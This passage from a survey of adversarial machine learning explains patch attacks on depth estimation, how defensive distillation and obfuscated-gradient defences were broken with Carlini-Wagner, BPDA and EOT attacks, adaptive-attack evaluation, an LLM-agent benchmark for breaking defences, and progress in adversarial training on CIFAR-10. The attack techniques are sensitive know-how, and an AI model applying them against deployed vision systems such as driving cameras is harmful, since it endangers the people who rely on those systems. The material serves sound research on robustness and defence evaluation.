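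*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) tested patches with a small unmanned vehicle that drove towards them and stopped 2 metres away. In each test, the vehicle collected about 144 pairs of images for the depth models to analyse. It had no separate depth sensor, so the researchers had to estimate the true distances from the images too. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale* (Zhao, Huai and colleagues, 2026) instead covered a whole vehicle with a texture designed to make it blend into the background in stereo models' depth estimates.

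Attackers can also mislead systems that estimate depth from a single camera, which can't compare two views. Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks Against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving*, put printed textures on model vehicles and caused errors of more than 10 metres. An attacker can also tamper with the camera instead of the vehicle ahead. *Adversarial camera stickers* fooled a classifier with a sticker of small dots on the lens. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) used scratches, which were designed on a collection of driving images and then tested on real, stationary cameras facing a car that either stood still or drove towards them. Under conditions that favoured the attack, the scratches shifted the estimated distance by much more than the models' ordinary error, but the size of the shift depended on the angle of the light.

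## Defences that were published and then broken

Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences against adversarial examples, and many failed under further testing. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. Often the defence had stopped only the attacks its designers tried, and the defended network was about as easy to fool as an undefended one.

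### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation is an early example. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) adapted it from a method for shrinking networks. In ordinary distillation, a small network learns from the soft labels of a large one instead of from the correct answers. Defensive distillation uses two networks of the same size. During training in both methods, the softmax divides every logit by a constant called the temperature before it computes the soft labels, so a high temperature makes them more even. Logits of 3, 2 and 0 give soft labels of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035 at a temperature of 1, but 0.356, 0.338 and 0.306 at a temperature of 20.

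The defence has four steps:

1. Train a network in the usual way, but at a high temperature.
2. Run it on the training images, still at that temperature, and record its soft labels.
3. Train a second network of the same design on those soft labels, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

Soft labels contain more information than a single correct class: for a badly written 7, they might be 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". Papernot and colleagues expected a network trained on soft labels to fit the training images less tightly and to change its output more gradually around each image.

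Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation with a targeted attack that uses gradients to pick the most influential input values and changes up to 112 of them by a large amount. Distillation at a temperature of 100 cut the attack's success rate from 95.89 to 0.45 per cent on MNIST and from 87.89 to 5.11 per cent on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. The average gradient size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images before distillation. The team took the smaller gradients as evidence that the network had become less sensitive to its input.

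Papernot and McDaniel (July 2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped FGSM. The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke it on MNIST in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They modified a standard attack by shrinking the numbers entering the softmax and making two other small changes. The modified attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4 per cent of images, changing an average of 4.7 per cent of the pixels.

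### The Carlini and Wagner attack

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner followed this with a more general attack. Like the search that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013, it minimises a sum of two terms, but it replaces the cross-entropy loss with a margin between logits. Writing Zᵢ for the logit of class i and t for the target class, the L2 version minimises

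‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( [largest Zᵢ(x′) among classes other than t] − Z_t(x′), −κ ).

The margin f is positive as long as some other class scores higher than the target. With κ set to 0, f reaches zero when the target's score equals the highest score among the other classes, and the attack then only shrinks δ. With a larger κ, the attack continues until the target's score is higher by κ, which gives a more confident wrong answer.

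As before, c balances the two terms. If c is too small, the best solution is to leave the image unchanged, and if it is too large, the attack reaches the target class quickly but does little to keep δ small. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. They also write each value of the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and adjust w instead of the value itself. Since tanh(w) lies between −1 and 1, this keeps every value between 0 and 1.

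The margin works on a distilled network because it bypasses the softmax. During training, the softmax divides the logits by a temperature of 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. The absolute values of an image's logits summed to 5.8 on average in an MNIST network trained without distillation and 482 in a distilled one. After training, the temperature returns to 1, and the softmax no longer scales down these large logits.

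Suppose an ordinary network gives logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for frog, and the distilled network gives 400, 200 and 0. The distilled network's soft label for dog is then e to the power −200, or about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for a 32-bit number and rounds to zero. The soft label for cat rounds to 1, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, so a gradient-based attack on that loss has no direction to follow. The margin between the cat and dog logits is 400 − 200 = 200. If a small change to the image lowers the cat logit by 1 and raises the dog logit by 2, the margin falls to 197, so an attack that aims for "dog" by reducing the margin still has a measurable change to follow.

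The choice of objective matters on undefended networks too. With random target classes on an ordinary MNIST network, attacks using the logit margin always succeeded. Attacks using the same margin computed from soft labels succeeded only 44 to 74 per cent of the time, depending on how Carlini and Wagner kept the pixel values in range. They explain that the slope of a loss based on soft labels can be about half a million times smaller at the original image than near the adversarial example. A value of c large enough to move the attack away from the original image is then far too large near the adversarial example.

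The attack, which also has L0 and L∞ versions, found an adversarial example for every image on both ordinary and distilled networks. The table gives the average perturbation size for random targets.

| Images and norm | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. That is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where distillation nearly doubled the size of the perturbations needed to fool the network. But the larger perturbations were only 0.023, or about 6 colour levels out of 255, which is within the usual budget of 8.

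They also repeated the temperature experiment. The older attack failed more often at higher temperatures, as Papernot and colleagues had found. With the new attack, the average distance to the nearest adversarial example on MNIST had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). Raising the temperature had disabled the older attack without moving the decision boundary.

An attacker could also fool the distilled network without using its gradients. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and tried them on the distilled one. Nearly all of them worked when κ was 40. Between two ordinary networks, a κ of 20 was enough, so distillation made transfer somewhat harder but did not prevent it. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why FGSM still failed on distilled networks after they corrected for the enlarged logits.

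### Three ways to hide a gradient

Distillation's problem turned out to be common. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed, but not proved, to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design leaves the attacker without a useful gradient. This can happen in three ways.

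*Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step whose output jumps instead of changing smoothly. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the value usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero.

*Stochastic gradients* vary because the defence is random. One defence resized each ImageNet picture to a random size and placed it at a random position in a larger frame. A gradient computed for one size and position can be misleading for the next.

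*Vanishing or exploding gradients* come from very long chains of calculation, in which multiplying the slopes together gives a result too small or too large to be useful. PixelDefend, for example, used a second network to rebuild each image pixel by pixel before passing it to the classifier.

For random defences, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, which is the expectation over transformation (EOT) method from the printed turtle. For shattered gradients, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced a substitute backward pass, which they call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Suppose a defence applies a function g to the image before the classifier f sees it. By the chain rule, the slope of the whole system is

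slope of f at g(x) × slope of g at x.

Suppose a defence g rounds every value to the nearest tenth. Both 0.74 and 0.741 become 0.7, so the slope of g there is 0. If the loss has a slope of 2 at 0.7, the gradient through g is 2 × 0 = 0. BPDA runs the image through the real defence, including the rounding, but replaces the slope of g with 1 when it computes the gradient, because g(x) is close to x and the slope of x is 1. The gradient is now 2, so the attack raises the value. Once the value passes 0.75, g rounds it to 0.8 and the loss rises. If g is not close to x, the attacker substitutes the slope of a smooth function that resembles g. These approximations make each step slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps.

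"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" deals with vanishing or exploding gradients mainly by searching only among images that the defence's long calculation would leave unchanged, so the attack can skip that calculation. BPDA can also bypass such a calculation, and the paper uses it against PixelDefend and a similar defence, Defense-GAN.

The table shows how the nine defences did. The datasets and budgets differ, so the rows are not a ranking.

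| Defence | Hidden gradient | Images | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Transforming the input | Shattered and stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
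| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner report that they completely broke six of the seven defences with obfuscated gradients and partly broke the seventh, Defense-GAN. They could not lower the reported accuracy under attack of the other two defences they tested, which leave the network's gradients usable.

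Total variance minimisation, one of the input transformations, drops random pixels and fills them in again. It had the lowest attack success rates in Kotyan and Vargas's CIFAR-10 tests, but their attack did not average over this randomness, so those rates may be a poor measure of its robustness.

### Signs of a hidden gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list five results that should make a researcher suspicious:

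- A one-step attack such as FGSM does better than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A much larger budget hardly raises the success rate.

Each of these signs is the opposite of what a working attack should produce. With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker can replace a cat with a dog outright, so an attack that still fails is a bad attack. Thermometer encoding showed the second sign before anyone broke it. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80 per cent accuracy under its designers' white-box attack, but only 67 per cent against adversarial images made on a different network. BPDA reduced its accuracy to 30 per cent, well below what adversarial training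 achieves alone. The coupled-oscillator network from 2026 shows the same sign, because perturbations from an ordinary network lowered its accuracy further than direct PGD did. A defence that shows none of these signs may still be weak.

### Thirteen more defences

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with a test against an adaptive attack, one designed for that particular defence, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether these tests were good enough. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, using only known techniques. They picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field, but they reported on every defence they picked. The designers of twelve defences agreed that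 the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

The table gives five results on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The defences in the last two rows can also reject an image as suspicious.

| Defence | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
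| Asymmetrical adversarial training, with a separate classifier | 30% | 11% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, detectors only | 55% | 37% |

The k-winners-take-all defence is designed to hide the gradient. Each layer of the network keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch many outputs on or off. This breaks the loss into many small regions, and the gradient in one region gives no information about the next. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image, which smoothed out the breaks and revealed the overall slope of the loss.

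This defence and ME-Net, which drops random pixels and reconstructs the image, both made adversarial training less effective. A network with the same design keeps over 40 per cent accuracy with adversarial training alone, but only 32 per cent when ME-Net is added. This is probably because hiding the gradient also weakens the attack used during training.

Another defence tried to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise to each image and checking how much the logits moved. Images made with PGD stand out because the network tends to classify them with unusual confidence, while those from attacks that look for the smallest change stand out because they are unusually close to the decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered an image until its logits matched those of a real image from another class. The defence's designers had reported detecting 71.4 per cent of adversarial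 examples. The matching attack lowered the detection rate to 17 per cent or less, and to zero once it also averaged over the noise.

Asymmetrical adversarial training is the most instructive failure, because its designers "seemed to have done everything right" and Tramèr and colleagues expected it to hold. It trains one detector per class. In one version, an ordinary classifier predicts a class, and the defence accepts the prediction only if that class's detector gives a high enough score. The designers' attack first fooled the classifier and then raised whichever wrong-class detector had the highest score. If the classifier predicts "dog" while the attack is raising the "frog" score, the loss improves but the dog detector still rejects the image, so the attack wastes part of its budget. Even an image that maximised this loss could fail to fool the defence.

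Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. To make their loss closer to consistent, they took each wrong class in turn, pushed the classifier to that class and then raised only the matching detector's score. They kept the best result across all the classes. This simpler attack reduced accuracy from 30 to 11 per cent.

One defence was tested with a faulty version of PGD that left out the step of taking the gradient's sign. The attack succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time with the cross-entropy loss, but over 32 per cent of the time with a logit-margin loss. Success rates with the two losses usually differ by a few percentage points at most, so the gap led Tramèr and colleagues to read the code.

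### What a sound evaluation requires

A claim of robustness has to be specific enough for someone else to refute. It should state the norm, the perturbation budget, the accuracy and what the attacker knows, and come with code and a trained network. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also warn against limiting the attacker's computing time. If an attack takes ten seconds on one network and one second on another, the first network is slower to attack but no more robust.

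The adaptive attack must come after the defence's design is final, and any later change to the defence requires a new attack. The attack should target the whole defence, or the one part the rest depends on, using a loss function that tracks the attack's success. AutoAttack is a useful minimum, but it is a fixed set of attacks that cannot adapt to a new design. If the defence includes adversarial training, evaluators should also report results for adversarial training alone.

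Testing a randomised defence requires care in how successful attacks are counted, as well as in how gradients are computed. When Tramèr and colleagues repeatedly submitted unaltered images to one of the thirteen defences, it misclassified them 5 to 10 per cent of the time, so an attacker could succeed just by trying again. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used a stricter count against random resizing, treating an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten, and still reduced its accuracy to zero.

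*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), a defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, combines several mechanisms that an evaluator may have to handle at once. According to a re-evaluation, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), the defence shrinks the image to several resolutions, adds noise, enlarges each copy to full size and adds noise again. The network receives all the copies together. The defence then takes class scores from several intermediate layers as well as the final layer, and combines them with a special rule. The original code also varies contrast and colour at random. A gradient from a single run reflects one draw of this randomness, so an attack has to average over many. It also has to raise the combined score of the wrong class, since fooling one layer may not be enough.

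### The cost of adaptive attacks

Defenders can fairly object that this standard takes a lot of work and has no clear end point. Tramèr and colleagues themselves insist that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", and no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. Experts had to read each defence's paper and code, guess its weak point and revise the attack when it failed. Few designers have that experience, and designers have little incentive to break their own work.

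Language models may reduce the labour of breaking defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents, programs in which a language model writes and runs code to complete a task. Each agent received a defence's description and code, and had to produce images that fooled the defence. The benchmark includes 51 real implementations from 46 papers, as well as 24 exercises from a Google self-study course, which are published defences rewritten to be easy to analyse.

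| | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The gap suggests that much of the difficulty lies in untidy research code rather than in the ideas behind the attacks. The researchers themselves could not get most of the defences they considered for the benchmark to run, even after a few hours' work. Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4 performed almost equally on the exercises but very differently on the real defences, so exercises are a poor guide to practical skill. The models' training data may have included published attacks on some of the defences, but in the earlier version of the study, giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly help. Newer models have since replaced both models in the table, so the figures describe 2025 rather than the present. A 37 per cent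 success rate is already useful for finding bad defences cheaply, but an agent's failure to break a defence is still weak evidence that the defence is good.

Evaluators would still have to decide when to stop looking for a better attack, even if attacks required fewer resources. Tramèr and colleagues stopped attacking asymmetrical adversarial training when it kept 11 and 37 per cent accuracy under their best attacks. The defence was simple and showed no sign of a hidden gradient, and doubling the number of PGD steps and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point. These are sensible reasons to think a better attack is unlikely, but they do not prove that none exists.

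## Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 from 2017 to today

Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples made against it. It was one of the two defences whose reported accuracy Athalye, Carlini and Wagner could not lower, and all the leading results on CIFAR-10 build on it. For perturbations with an L∞ norm of at most 8/255, the best robust accuracy has risen from 44 per cent in 2017 to about 74 per cent today.

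### One training step

Mądry and colleagues wanted weights that keep the loss low even under the worst permitted perturbation, the min-max problem from the first section. Each training step approximates this in two stages:

1. Take a batch of training images and attack each one with PGD while the weights stay fixed. On CIFAR-10, they used 7 steps.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights on the altered images, and adjust the weights slightly to lower that loss.

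The next step attacks the updated network, so the perturbations keep changing as the network learns.

Here is one step of adversarial training for a classifier with two input values, which answers "cat" when the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive. The weights are 1 and 2, the training image is a cat with values 0.8 and 0.1, and ε is 0.2. Both weights are positive, so the attack lowers both values by 0.2, to 0.6 and −0.1, and the score falls from 1.0 to 0.4. The update then changes each weight in proportion to its perturbed input value. The table shows the result for a step size of 1 on the cross-entropy loss.

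| | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1 | 2 |
| After training on the unaltered image | 1.22 | 2.03 |
| After training on the attacked image | 1.24 | 1.96 |

Ordinary training makes the classifier rely more on the second value. Adversarial training reduces that reliance, because an attacker can reverse the sign of a value as small as 0.1.

The update treats the perturbation as fixed, although changing the weights could make a different perturbation the worst one. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks aren't perfectly smooth, and PGD finds the worst perturbation only approximately, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily during training.

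Their CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 95.2 per cent with ordinary training and 87.3 per cent with adversarial training. Very small networks could learn the task with ordinary training, but gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD. A robust network needs a more complicated decision boundary because it has to keep a box of permitted images around each training image on the correct side, not just the training image itself.

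Robustness also depended on the attack used in training. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples with a large perturbation budget, it learned to recognise the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces. It classified unaltered images poorly and had no resistance to PGD.

Later tests mostly support their conjecture that no other gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD. Under AutoAttack, introduced in 2020, the version of their network on the RobustBench leaderboard has an accuracy of 44.04 per cent, less than 2 points below the 45.8 per cent they measured with PGD.

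### TRADES: a penalty for changing the answer

Training only on attacked images gives the network no separate reason to do well on unaltered ones. TRADES, a method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, splits the loss into two parts:

L(θ, x, y) + β · [ max over δ in S of D(x, x + δ) ].

The first part is the ordinary loss on the original image. In the second, D measures how much the soft labels change when the attacker adds δ, and is zero if they don't change. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all classes of p · ln(p ÷ q), where p is a class's soft label for the original image and q is its soft label for the altered one.

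For the cat from the first section, the perturbation moved the soft labels from 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035 to 0.433, 0.528 and 0.039, which makes D about 0.157. The ordinary loss was 0.35, so with β set to 5 the total is 0.35 + 5 × 0.157, or about 1.13. Only the ordinary loss uses the correct class. The penalty would be just as low for a network that called the cat a dog with and without the perturbation, so the ordinary loss is needed to train the network to give the right answer, which the penalty then helps keep stable.

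A higher β should increase robustness but reduce clean accuracy. Wu, Song and colleagues measured this in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, using a vision transformer they trained with 50 million generated images.

| β | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.21% | 94.35% | 94.07% | 93.39% | 93.07% |
| Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | 71.22% | 71.31% | 71.06% | 70.98% | 70.69% |

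For this network, clean accuracy fell at every step, while robust accuracy hardly changed and was highest at 3. The best value depends on the network's design. Earlier work had found that 5 was best for the convolutional networks that dominate the leaderboard.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Comparing defences fairly requires attacking them all in the same way, without an expert tuning the attack each time. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, lists the four attacks that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein combined in AutoAttack:

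- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that adjusts itself. It starts with large steps and shortens them when the loss stops improving.
- APGD-DLR is the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, and succeeds if that perturbation fits the budget.
- Square Attack is the random search described earlier.

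The second loss deals with the problem that made defensive distillation look robust. Writing Z for the logits, it is

−(Z of the correct class − largest other Z) ÷ (largest Z − third-largest Z).

With logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for frog, a correctly classified cat has a loss of −(4 − 2) ÷ (4 − 0) = −0.5. A distilled network with logits of 400, 200 and 0 has the same loss, so enlarging the logits no longer makes the gradient vanish. The loss becomes positive when a wrong class has the largest logit.

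AutoAttack cannot adapt to unusual designs, so RobustBench ranks only defences that have generally nonzero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and do not run an optimisation loop when classifying an image. These rules exclude many designs that hide gradients, but also some defences that might work.

The leaderboard also records each network's best known robust accuracy, which can come from an adaptive attack, and ranks networks by it. MeanSparse, a step added to a trained network, replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself, so small changes to those values have no effect. One network with MeanSparse has a robust accuracy of 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack, the highest figure on the RobustBench list of April 2026. But replacing those values also flattens the gradient, and PGD with BPDA, the substitute backward pass, lowers the figure to 73.10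 per cent. The same network without MeanSparse has 73.71 per cent and ranks first. On another network, MeanSparse raised the AutoAttack figure from 71.07 to 72.08 per cent, but the adaptive attack lowered it to 68.94 per cent.

### What raised the record

The table follows the best results on that list, measured by best known robust accuracy. Most of these networks are WideResNets, a convolutional design. The first number in a WideResNet's name is the number of layers, and the second is how many times wider the layers are than in a basic version.

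| Year | Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 (Mądry and colleagues) | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 (TRADES) | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | Real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | Real | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
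| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Entries are dated by conference publication, except those from 2020 and 2021, which are dated by first release. No entry from 2022 beat the best one from 2021.

TRADES accounts for most of the first rise, since the network's design did not change. The second rise, in 2019, came from extra unlabelled photographs, whose classes an ordinary classifier guessed. In 2020 researchers combined extra photographs with a much larger network, WideResNet-70-16. On the leaderboard, the same network trained on CIFAR-10 alone reached 57.14 per cent, so the extra photographs added almost 9 points. The larger network helped mainly when it had these photographs to train on. It then beat a WideResNet-28-10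 by 3 points, whereas without them it did only slightly better than a WideResNet-34-20, which reached 56.82 per cent.

Progress without extra images was slower. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, 2023) charts the best such results, starting at 44.04 per cent. According to the chart, after TRADES, early stopping raised the best result to 53.42 per cent, new ways of altering the training images raised it to 60.07 per cent, and a redesigned network raised it to 61.10 per cent. Early stopping ends training before the network starts to memorise its training images. If training continued past that point, the network would get better at resisting attacks on those images but worse at resisting attacks on new ones.

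Generated images can make up for the shortage of photographs. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic images in many small steps, and it can produce as many new CIFAR-10 images as a training run needs. The first large gain from better generators came in 2023, when *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* scored 4.6 points higher than its 2021 predecessor with the same network design and half as many generated images. The second 2023 entry changed the network's architecture and gained only another 0.38 points.

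Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images while keeping the vision transformer and the length of training the same. They measured robust accuracy with 40 steps of PGD, a slightly weaker attack than AutoAttack.

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
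| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Without generated images, the transformer trained on the same 50,000 photographs a thousand times, and its low clean accuracy suggests that it memorised them. Training only on generated images keeps almost all the benefit, although the diffusion model that produced them was trained on real photographs.

Their best network, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, reached a robust accuracy of 74.97 per cent under AutoAttack, higher than the leaderboard's leader, with a clean accuracy of 95.76 per cent. It was not on the April 2026 list, so the figure is the researchers' own. Longer training raised robust accuracy more than the transformer design credited in the title. After 2,000 passes over the data, a smaller transformer reached 71.31 per cent, only slightly above the 70.69 per cent of a WideResNet with three times as many parameters. The large transformer reached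 72.17 per cent after 2,000 passes and gained another 2.8 points by 10,000.

### A predicted ceiling near 90 per cent

If more images and longer training keep helping, it is natural to ask how far they can go. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who trained the leaderboard's present leader, tried to answer this by fitting a formula to hundreds of training runs. They used eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters, 5 million to 100 million generated images, and generators of varying quality. For a network with N parameters and D training images, their main formula is

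loss = A ÷ Nʳ + B ÷ Dˢ + E.

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E is the loss that remains when both are infinite. B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images, which the researchers measured with a standard score of how closely the images match real ones as a group. After they fitted the formula on some generators, it accurately predicted the loss for two others.

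The fit implies that networks and datasets should grow at about the same rate, each roughly doubling when the computing budget quadruples. Earlier leaders had used networks that were too large for their datasets. With the same computing budget as the 2023 WideResNet-70-16, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million and reached 71.59 per cent, about one percentage point higher. They then used a larger budget for their record network.

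The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90 per cent, even with unlimited, perfectly realistic training images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the record network needed. This would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

To explain the ceiling, three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 test images that the record network got wrong before or after AutoAttack altered them. The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four named the right class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images, or about 7 per cent of the test set, were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. In 39 per cent of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the perturbation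 had created a recognisable object of another class.

Assuming people would have classified all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46 per cent, almost exactly the predicted ceiling. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49 per cent and the estimate for people to 96.46 per cent.

The agreement between the two figures is tentative, because the formula extrapolates far beyond any trained network and three colleagues are a small sample. They also misclassified some of the unaltered versions, so part of their error comes from tiny, unclear photographs and not from the attack. But the invalid images show that permitted changes at 8/255 do alter the true class for a noticeable share of CIFAR-10, contrary to the usual assumption. A network that kept its original answer on those images would score better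 on the benchmark but disagree with what people see.

### The loss of clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs somewhat. In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues used an example to explain how this can happen even with unlimited data.

Suppose each image has one strong input value, +1 or −1, that matches the class 95 per cent of the time. It also has 100 weak values, each averaging +0.3 for one class and −0.3 for the other, with random noise of standard deviation 1. A single weak value has the right sign only 62 per cent of the time. Averaging all 100 reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.1, so the average has the right sign 99.9 per cent of the time.

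If an attacker can change every value by up to 0.6, the weak values of the first class average −0.3 instead of +0.3, so a classifier that uses them is wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. The attacker cannot change the sign of the strong value, which is still right 95 per cent of the time. Ordinary training favours the weak values. Adversarial training favours the strong one, which lowers clean accuracy by 4.9 points but gives 95 per cent robust accuracy. More training images wouldn't recover the lost clean accuracy, because the strong value is less informative.

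*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the actual loss for all 186 networks on four RobustBench leaderboards. The table gives averages. Its "similar design" column compares each network with an ordinarily trained one of the same or a closely related architecture.

| Test | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Points below the best ordinary network | Points below a similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
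| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 12.01 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.71 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.47 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.88 | 8.52 |

The comparison with the best ordinary network overstates how much accuracy is lost through adversarial training, because that network often also has a better design. The last column is fairer, although about half of its comparisons use a related architecture because Bunzel had no figure for the exact one. On CIFAR-100, the gap shrinks to 13.96 points when only exact matches are counted.

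These averages also include many older networks, and the loss of clean accuracy has shrunk as training sets have grown. For the WideResNet-70-16 from 2020, extra photographs raised clean accuracy from 85.29 to 91.10 per cent and robust accuracy from 57.14 to 65.87 per cent. Both figures also rose in Wu and colleagues' experiment with generated images. In 2017 adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by 7.9 points. The WideResNet-70-16 from 2023 is only about 2 points below the 95.34 per cent that Bunzel uses for its ordinary counterpart, and Wu and colleagues' best transformer is slightly above that figure.

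Much of the early networks' loss in clean accuracy therefore came from too little data rather than from a conflict between accuracy and robustness. The two goals may still conflict, however. The ordinary networks in these comparisons were trained without tens of millions of generated images, and might also have improved with them. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks are still, on average, 5.85 points below the best ordinary one in clean accuracy. In Wu and colleagues' test of β, clean accuracy fell as the penalty grew, even with 50 million generated images.

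Combining a robust network with an ordinary one can also reduce the loss of accuracy on unaltered images. MixedNUTS, one such combination on the leaderboard, has 95.19 per cent clean accuracy and 69.71 per cent robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 1.5 points higher than the leader's, but its robust accuracy is about 4 points lower.

### Attacks outside the training budget

A network trained against perturbations up to a given size may fail against slightly larger ones. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network with an L∞ budget of 0.3, and its accuracy fell sharply when they raised the attack budget slightly above that. Attacks that use a different norm can do more damage, as Kotyan and Vargas showed with three-pixel attacks on an L∞-trained network.

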